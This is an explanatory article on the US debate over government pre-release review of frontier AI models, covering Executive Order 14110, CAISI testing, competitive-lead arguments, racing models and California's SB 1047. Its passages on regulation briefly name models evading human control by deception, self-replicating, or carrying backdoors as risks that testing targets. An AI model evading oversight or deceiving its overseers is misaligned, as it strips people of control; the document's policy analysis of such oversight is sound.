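# Competitive advantage as an argument against US government review of AI models

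## What pre-release review of AI models is and who argues over it

Pre-release review means that a government, or someone it appoints, examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it. In the United States, the dispute over such review concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable yet built.

The case for reviewing a model before release is that release is hard to undo. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software will find them for an extortionist as well as for the hospital's engineers. Opponents of review object partly to the expense and partly to the delay. Some executives, investors and allied advisers argue that the delay would make their company, or their country, lose its lead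 over rivals.

### Forms of oversight

"Review" covers arrangements of very different strength. The table puts the main ones in order, from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Form | Who acts | When | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The developer writes its own rules and tests its own model | Usually before release | No, the developer decides |
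| Voluntary testing | Government evaluators test a model that the developer chooses to hand over | Before release, after it, or both | No |
| Compulsory sharing of test results | The developer runs the tests and must report the results | During development and as results come in | No, unless another law gives it that power |
| Outside audit | An auditor from outside the company checks the model or the company's procedures | Before release or at set intervals | Only if the law makes release depend on the audit |
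| Licensing | A government agency examines the model and decides | Before release | Yes, release without approval is illegal |

A safety policy is a document in which a developer lists the dangers it will test for and the precautions it promises to take, and nobody outside the company has to agree with its conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), complained that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from assessors they choose. Still, by May 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos because of its cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, acknowledged that people see this as an attempt to be responsible, but objected that it makes the public's safety depend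 on who the chief executive is.

In voluntary testing, outsiders examine a model only on terms the developer accepts. Compulsory sharing of results removes the developer's choice but does not necessarily tell the government more, because officials who receive a company's own test report may learn less than officials who have spent two weeks with the model. The table therefore ranks legal force, not depth of scrutiny.

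Audits vary even more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, already examines models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with the companies' permission, and publishes its findings. Hatheway notes that the developers METR works with also give it computing credits. An audit required by law, done by an auditor the company neither chooses nor pays, would be much stronger.

Licensing, also called pre-approval or preclearance, is the form of review that opponents most often warn against. It is usually compared to the regulation of medicines. A drug company must run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules and may not sell a drug until the agency approves it. A power to halt deployment differs from licensing in that a developer may release a model unless the government intervenes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*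 that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called that month for a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

A review can also be de facto licensing, which means it is voluntary in law but companies cannot refuse it in practice, perhaps because the government is a large customer or can penalize refusal in other ways. People often disagree about whether a given scheme fits that description.

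### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

President Joe Biden created the first federal reporting duty for frontier models on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

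Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception.

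Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system or try to misuse it to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to hand over whatever red-team results they had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

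Since nobody can measure "serious risk" before a model exists, the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general model threshold at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below that speed.

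The reporting duty gave officials information but no power to block a release. Biden also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment and publication of models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (cited in Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which also revoked other orders by his predecessor.

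### CAISI and its testing agreements

Voluntary testing continued after the reporting duty ended. The body responsible for it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to the announcement reprinted in AIwire's *US AI Safety Institute Collaborates with Anthropic and OpenAI on AI Safety* (2024).

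The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the approach at an awards ceremony shortly before, saying that people would want somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, "and we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the remark from the trade publication Deadline. By October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

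On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the agreements now cover all five major US frontier developers, though that count leaves out Meta.

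The tests concentrate on national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* defines CAISI's remit as "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The remit also includes checking foreign models for backdoors and assessing how far foreign rivals have come. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test whether a model is able to write an exploit it would normally refuse to write. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

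No statute establishes the centre, so its survival depends on the administration in office. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Hatheway objected that a body working by voluntary agreement and calling itself industry's "primary point of contact" is not independent of industry, however rigorous its tests. She also wanted evaluators to examine privacy and information integrity, which the security tests leave out.

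The centre is also short of money and staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Congress had begun asking about those reports in August. On 16 October 2026, however, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

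CAISI's testing is no longer the only federal scheme. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

### The parties

Frontier developers share an interest in avoiding delay but disagree about which rules they would accept, and several have changed their minds. Their chief executives usually speak for them. Their staff form a separate group in the debate, since some disagree with their employers and researchers move between companies, government and outside groups. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director in 2026 and lost the post after four days. Tom's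 Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in an open dispute with the administration.

Investors hold stakes in the large developers, in the small companies that compete with them, or in both. An investor in many start-ups may therefore fear a rule that large developers could afford to follow more easily than start-ups could. Trade associations lobby for many companies, so a member can oppose a bill without doing so under its own name.

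Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, both work on AI policy in the White House. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics of the move told the Associated Press that political officials might mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a task force that Trump set up in October 2026 to recommend a federal response to advanced AI.

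Congress could replace all of these voluntary schemes with a statute. Members have introduced bills that would do so, including one requiring evaluation of certain models before deployment. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues describe the Democrat Lori Trahan reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. States can also legislate, as California and New York have done, unless federal law overrides theirs, which is called preemption.

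### Influence and regulatory capture

Companies put their case to these officials through several channels, some of which leave a much better record than others. The most direct is a call or meeting between a chief executive and a president, governor or cabinet secretary, which the public may never learn about unless a participant talks. Formal comments are the most public channel. When an agency proposes a rule or requests information, anyone may write in, and the agency normally publishes the replies. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and disclose their clients, their fees and the bills they worked on, but not which changes they asked for. Companies also spend money on elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

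Personal access to officials can matter a great deal, or at least appear to. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied the Trump administration for months to allow sales of its H200 chip to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed. That decision concerned exports, not the review of models, and the timing does not prove that the lobbying caused it.

Regulatory capture means bending regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. People use the term in two opposite senses. In one, companies weaken the rules by getting a duty deleted, a penalty reduced, or an agency kept too small to do its job. In the other, companies welcome rules and shape them to hurt rivals. For example, if a licence cost $5 million in testing and legal work, a developer with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up or a university group might give up.

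Because "capture" has two senses, a company can be accused of it whatever it does. By August 2026, for instance, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may have wanted a competent examiner, but a critic could argue that a better-funded voluntary centre makes a compulsory regulator less likely, or that established companies find testing easier than newcomers do. The request alone doesn't show which reading is right, so it helps to know who would bear the cost of a proposal, who would be exempt, and whether the company supported the same text in private.

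The question is how far fear of losing a lead in AI has changed what US governments did. Official language is a poor guide, because presidents have invoked American leadership both when adding oversight and when removing it. Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead" in the order that created the reporting duty. Trump, in his order of June 2026, credited the country's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It is also unclear how much this fear contributed to the repeal of Biden's order. The repeal ended the reporting duty, but a new president of the other party was revoking his predecessor's orders in bulk, and might well have revoked this one even if no company had complained. Better evidence comes from cases where a proposal changed between draft and signature, and where the record shows who objected, on what grounds, and what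 other pressures favored the same change.

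## The argument that review costs a competitive lead

People who warn that government review would make the United States or its companies lose "the lead" may mean any of four things. The country could fall behind China, a company could lose to an American rival that skips review, researchers and investors could go elsewhere, or a developer could reveal its secrets by showing its model to outsiders before release. These claims rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not apply to the others. For instance, if a law bound every American developer equally, no company would need to fear a domestic rival that skipped review, but the law would not slow Chinese developers.

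### Four claims about a lost lead

The China claim has the most prominent supporters. In May 2026, when President Trump postponed an order on voluntary review, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had told Trump that some people in the industry feared voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument about facial recognition in his 2018 Senate testimony, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold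 Washington an AI race*, which also quotes Andreessen's essay.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch a super PAC against policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". But people who believe the United States is in an AI race with China need not oppose review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and concluded that Washington should tighten export controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure.

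Competition with China is a reason to oppose review only if review slows American developers, Chinese developers avoid a similar delay, the American lead is short enough for the lost time to matter, and coming second does lasting harm. Sacks relied on the second condition in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But it is doubtful that the order had slowed anyone, since it gave officials no power to delay a release.

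The claim about a domestic rival assumes that the rival can lawfully skip the review and that customers or investors reward whoever releases first. It doesn't depend on China. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90-day window in the draft order of May 2026 is a real disadvantage for a company that takes part, because it ships later than one that doesn't, but they think the security benefit is worth it. The obvious remedy is to make every developer take part, which some developers later requested.

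The claim that talent and investment would leave depends on another place offering lighter rules as well as the chips, capital and colleagues that a frontier developer needs. It also depends on what triggers the duty, because a laboratory that moves to Dubai but keeps its American customers must still comply with a law that covers any model sold in the United States. The claim is stronger against a single state's law than against a federal one, at least where the state regulates development within its borders, because a company can cross a state line without losing access to American money or chips.

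The risk of exposing secrets depends mainly on what the examiner receives. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns how it behaves, while one who holds a copy of its parameters has something a thief could run. For a developer to lose its lead this way, someone must also leak or steal the material, and a rival must be able to use it before the public release would have revealed the same thing. Developers already give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards by agreement, so they evidently find some of this risk tolerable. The draft order would give more organizations access by providing models early to outside "trusted partners". Frazier and Rozenshtein worry more about how these partners are selected, since officials would help choose them and could favor some companies. They do not include leaked secrets or departing talent among the concerns they attribute to Sacks.

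### Delay measured against the lead

How much a delay matters depends partly on how long the lead is. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, by an average of four months since January. Separately, it found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

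A 14-day review equals about 11% of a four-month lag (14 of roughly 122 days). At a rate of 14 points a year, the frontier advances roughly half a point in that time. The table applies the same calculation to longer reviews and adds a comparison with the American lead over China, which Epoch AI estimates has averaged seven months since 2023.

| Length of review | Share of the 4-month open-weight lag | Frontier progress in that time | Share of the 7-month lead over China |
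|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 0.5 points | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 1.2 points | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 3.5 points | 42% |

On these figures, a two-week review would have a small effect on the lead and a 90-day review would have a large one. A claim that review would or would not lose the lead therefore omits the most important factor if it doesn't specify how long the review would take.

The open-weight column is a poor way to judge the claim about China, although people often use it for that. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish open-weight models too, and some Chinese companies keep their best ones closed. The comparison between countries is more relevant, but the gap varies widely. Epoch puts the smallest American lead since 2023 at four months and the largest at 14, so a 90-day review could equal anywhere from 21% to 74% of the lead.

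Even the four-month figure depends on how the lead is measured. Epoch also put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The two figures can diverge because capability rises in jumps. The lag in months is counted from the date a closed model first reached the open model's level, while the gap in points is measured against the best closed model available now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) drew the same distinction using another index. It found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model scored nine points higher. If the lead is Epoch's 8-point gap, a 90-day review uses up about 43% of it instead of 74%.

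An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months, and a Mozilla report of September 2026, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put it at just over four. But *How far behind are open models*, which compared public benchmarks with private ones, suggested that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This seems plausible, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. If so, four months could be closer to eight.

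The Chinese company Moonshot reopened the argument in July 2026 when it released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), published the day after the release, reported results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had chosen. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The US lead looks longer in cybersecurity, where federal review has concentrated. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A 30-day review would equal about a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day review a little under half.

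### What a late release actually delays

In all these calculations, each day of review shortens the lead by a day. That overstates the loss in some respects and understates it in others.

Review delays a model's release, but the developer can keep training its next model while it waits. It can also use the unreleased model internally unless the rules forbid it. The delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. A company that releases a model every six months and waits 90 days each time still releases one every six months, each 90 days later than it otherwise would. The loss grows only if a late release slows the research behind the next model, for example because the company has less revenue to spend on chips or learns less from its users. That can happen, and the calculations above don't include it.

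The government's tests can also run alongside the company's own. Suppose a developer planned to spend 45 days testing a finished model. If officials begin on the same day, a 30-day review adds no delay and a 90-day review adds 45 days. The overlap saves less time when evaluators need the final version and the developer keeps changing it until the last week.

Delaying a company's release of a model may also hold back its rivals. Once a model is public, competitors can ask it millions of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. If rivals learned everything this way, a 90-day delay would set them back 90 days too, and the gap between released models would hardly change. Most rivals also do their own research, so the delay would shorten the company's lead by somewhere between zero and 90 days.

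Queues can make developers wait much longer than the review itself takes. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt whether CAISI has the resources for the job, and they cite an observation by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, that developers had recently released six models in three months. If six models arrived 15 days apart and a single team of evaluators needed 30 days for each, the first developer would wait 30 days. The sixth would submit its model on day 75 and wait 105 days, until the team finished on day 180. With a second team, nobody would wait longer than 30 days. An underfunded review office can therefore cause the delay its opponents predict, so anyone who fears delay has a reason to want the office well staffed.

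A developer can lead on benchmarks and still lose customers to a cheaper model that is seven months behind. Open-weight models cost less to run, and customers can install them on their own machines. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that the large AI companies "don't have huge moats", despite their many users. Review might even help a developer's sales. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models whose risks they can't judge. The two offer no measurements of this, and it is hard to say how many buyers think that way.

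### A game with two companies

Developers might all prefer to be reviewed and still avoid it, each for fear of losing ground to the others. This can be shown as a game in which companies A and B each decide whether to submit a model for review or skip review. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| | B submits | B skips |
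|---|---|---|
| **A submits** | 9, 9 | 4, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B submits, A gets 9 by submitting and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 4 by submitting and 5 by skipping. Skipping is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that A does better by skipping whatever B does. The game is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both companies skip and get 5 each, although each would have got 9 if both had submitted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a duty that binds both companies solves it by removing the option to skip.

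The government does not have to make submission mandatory. A penalty worth more than 1 for skipping review would make submitting the better choice in both columns, as would a reward worth more than 1 for submitting, such as a better chance of federal contracts. If the reward were very large, critics could fairly call the scheme de facto licensing.

Suppose the duty lets a foreign developer beyond the reach of American law take some amount from each company that it could not otherwise have taken. If it takes 3 from each, the companies end up with 6 each, which is still better than the 5 they would get with no duty. If it takes 4, they get 5 either way. If it takes more than 4, both companies are worse off than if both had skipped review. The China claim can therefore defeat the case for a uniform duty, but only if the loss to China exceeds what the companies gain by no longer undercutting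 each other.

Someone who thinks review is useless would object to the payoffs of 5, which assume that unreviewed releases hurt the companies themselves, for instance through accidents that frighten customers or provoke Congress into harsher rules. If review never caught anything, two companies that skipped it might get 10 each, and requiring review would only lower each payoff by 1. The game also leaves out effects on the public. A company could lose from review while everyone else gained, and the government would then have good reason to require it.

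In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine a similar matrix for countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. They warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs. That warning applies here too, because skipping is dominant due to the order, while the threshold of 4 depends on the exact numbers. They also argue that racing is not in a country's interest at all, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, promises less than its advocates expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

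*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that a player's taste for risk only partly explained unsafe choices, which could also result from early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. They recommend reducing competitive pressure. This supports the case for uniform rules, though company boards may not behave like volunteers in a game.

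The players in that experiment also bore the risk they created. Unsafe developers do too in *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. When a real AI system helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that developed it, so the company has less reason to be cautious than the experiment's players did.

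### What approval did to makers of medical devices

The two-company game assumes that a uniform duty burdens every company equally, but evidence from medical device regulation suggests that it may not. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to bring a new kind of device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with later entrants. The pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a later entrant. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

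Earlier research on drugs had found the reverse, with an advantage for early movers. Stern's device data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compare each pioneer with the first follower in the same category. Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the difficulty of assessing new technology does not seem to explain why pioneers wait longer. Part of the burden may come from how the regulator handles a new category, which the regulator can change.

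If AI review worked the same way, the first developer to submit a model with a new dangerous ability would wait while officials worked out how to test it, and its rivals would benefit from the method. In the game's terms, under a uniform duty the leader might score 7 and the follower 9. The leader would still prefer that to 5, but would have a reasonable complaint. The length of the device delay is a poor guide to AI review, because device makers often have to run clinical trials, whereas the federal proposals for AI concern weeks of testing. A wait of 7.2 months would be longer than the whole open-weight lag.

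Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, offers opponents of review stronger evidence. He compared types of medical device that the FDA moved into a lighter category of regulation with similar types that it did not move. After a move from the strictest category to the middle one, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 200% relative to the comparison groups. Ten times as many companies without a previously approved device entered the market. Small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation most. Rogers found no spillover to similar device types, so the new work does not seem to have been diverted from them. He cites average approval costs of $75 million in the strictest category and $24 million in the middle one. The results support a version of the claim about investment, that heavy approval costs can stop people from starting projects even if nobody moves abroad.

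He also found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. That finding may not carry over to AI, because the FDA lightened the rules for established products whose safety record it could already examine, such as soft contact lenses. A frontier model with a new cyber capability has no such record, and Rogers himself calls testing before sale particularly compelling for potentially high-risk, groundbreaking innovations. Adverse events fell when devices moved from the middle category to the lightest, possibly because their makers lost the protection that FDA approval gives against some claims for damages. The parallel for AI would be lighter review combined with heavier liability, rather than lighter review alone.

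### Racing, safety and the language of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how careful to be, rather than only whether to submit, as in the two-company game. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

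A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/*n*. It keeps cutting safety until gain and cost are equal, which happens at

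*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, *s* is 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it drops to zero.

Better information about capabilities can increase the risk. For two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, full information can be safer than private information. This matters for the design of review because CAISI assesses foreign rivals' progress as well as testing American models. Publishing precise rankings could intensify the race, but keeping the results confidential would give the public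 less to judge by.

The formula also shows the effect of a uniform rule. In the case without information, every team picks the same safety level, so capability alone decides who wins. If a regulator forced all of them up to complete safety, each would keep its 1/*n* chance of winning and there would be no disasters. The odds change if a rival is outside the rule. If one team is bound to complete safety and its only rival takes no precautions, the rival wins 87.5% of the time when *μ* is 2. When *μ* is 10, capability counts for much more than skipping precautions, and the rival wins only about 60% of the time. In the model, the rival's victory is certain to cause a disaster.

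The China claim therefore depends on how much speed a developer gains by being careless, which can't be determined from the model. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas companies keep releasing new AI models and several can prosper at once. Armstrong and his colleagues also leave out regulators, though they suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow.

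Enmity in the model is an attitude, so the way people talk about AI can change it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talking about AI as a race, as well as actually racing, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that some of the competition was real, since research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He was describing a contest in which a rival's success counts as defeat, which pushes *e* towards 1 in the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder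 to debate in public.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Some of the evidence is in the Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote. It reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so the publication is not neutral, but readers can check these points against Chinese policy documents.

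This evidence weakens the premise that coming second would do lasting harm, because that premise depends on a rival government seizing a permanent advantage. It does not refute the China claim, however. Moonshot and Z.ai can close the gap whether or not Beijing has told them to, and American developers lose customers to them either way.

Fear of losing an AI race could bring one about. Verity Harding, a former policy chief at DeepMind, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as Washington published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant there said this made it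 very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

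## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI bill, warned in 2024 that it would help China, drive companies out of the state and expose developers' secrets. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. By August, it had attracted more disdain from big technology companies, founders and investors than any of the dozens of other AI bills proposed in the state that year, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

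The Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May. After Wiener amended it in August, the Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate passed it again 30–9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed a much narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later.

### What SB 1047 required

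As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's reporting duty, and at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

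Developers had to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

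Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets, and the attorney general could ask for the full text.

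Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same prohibition applied to most internal uses other than training and evaluation. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

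The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

SB 1047 was not a licensing law, because no agency had to examine a model or approve its release. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that the bill "doesn't have a licensing regime". The developer judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and it could send the attorney general its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. A court could have halted a release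 at the attorney general's request, but a developer that heard nothing from the state could go ahead.

The bill therefore set no waiting period to compare with a developer's lead. Any delay would have come from the developer's own tests, and the leading developers already ran such tests under their own policies.

### The competitive claims in the companies' letters

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal rules would help the country "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024). He also predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

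Kwon's main objection was that the state, rather than the federal government, would be regulating. He wrote that weapons risks belonged with federal agencies, which had the expertise, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He praised Biden's executive order and endorsed a bill in Congress to back the federal AI Safety Institute. He was therefore using China to argue for federal rules over state ones, not against all rules, and the same preference lay behind the later push for federal preemption. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is fair, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain.

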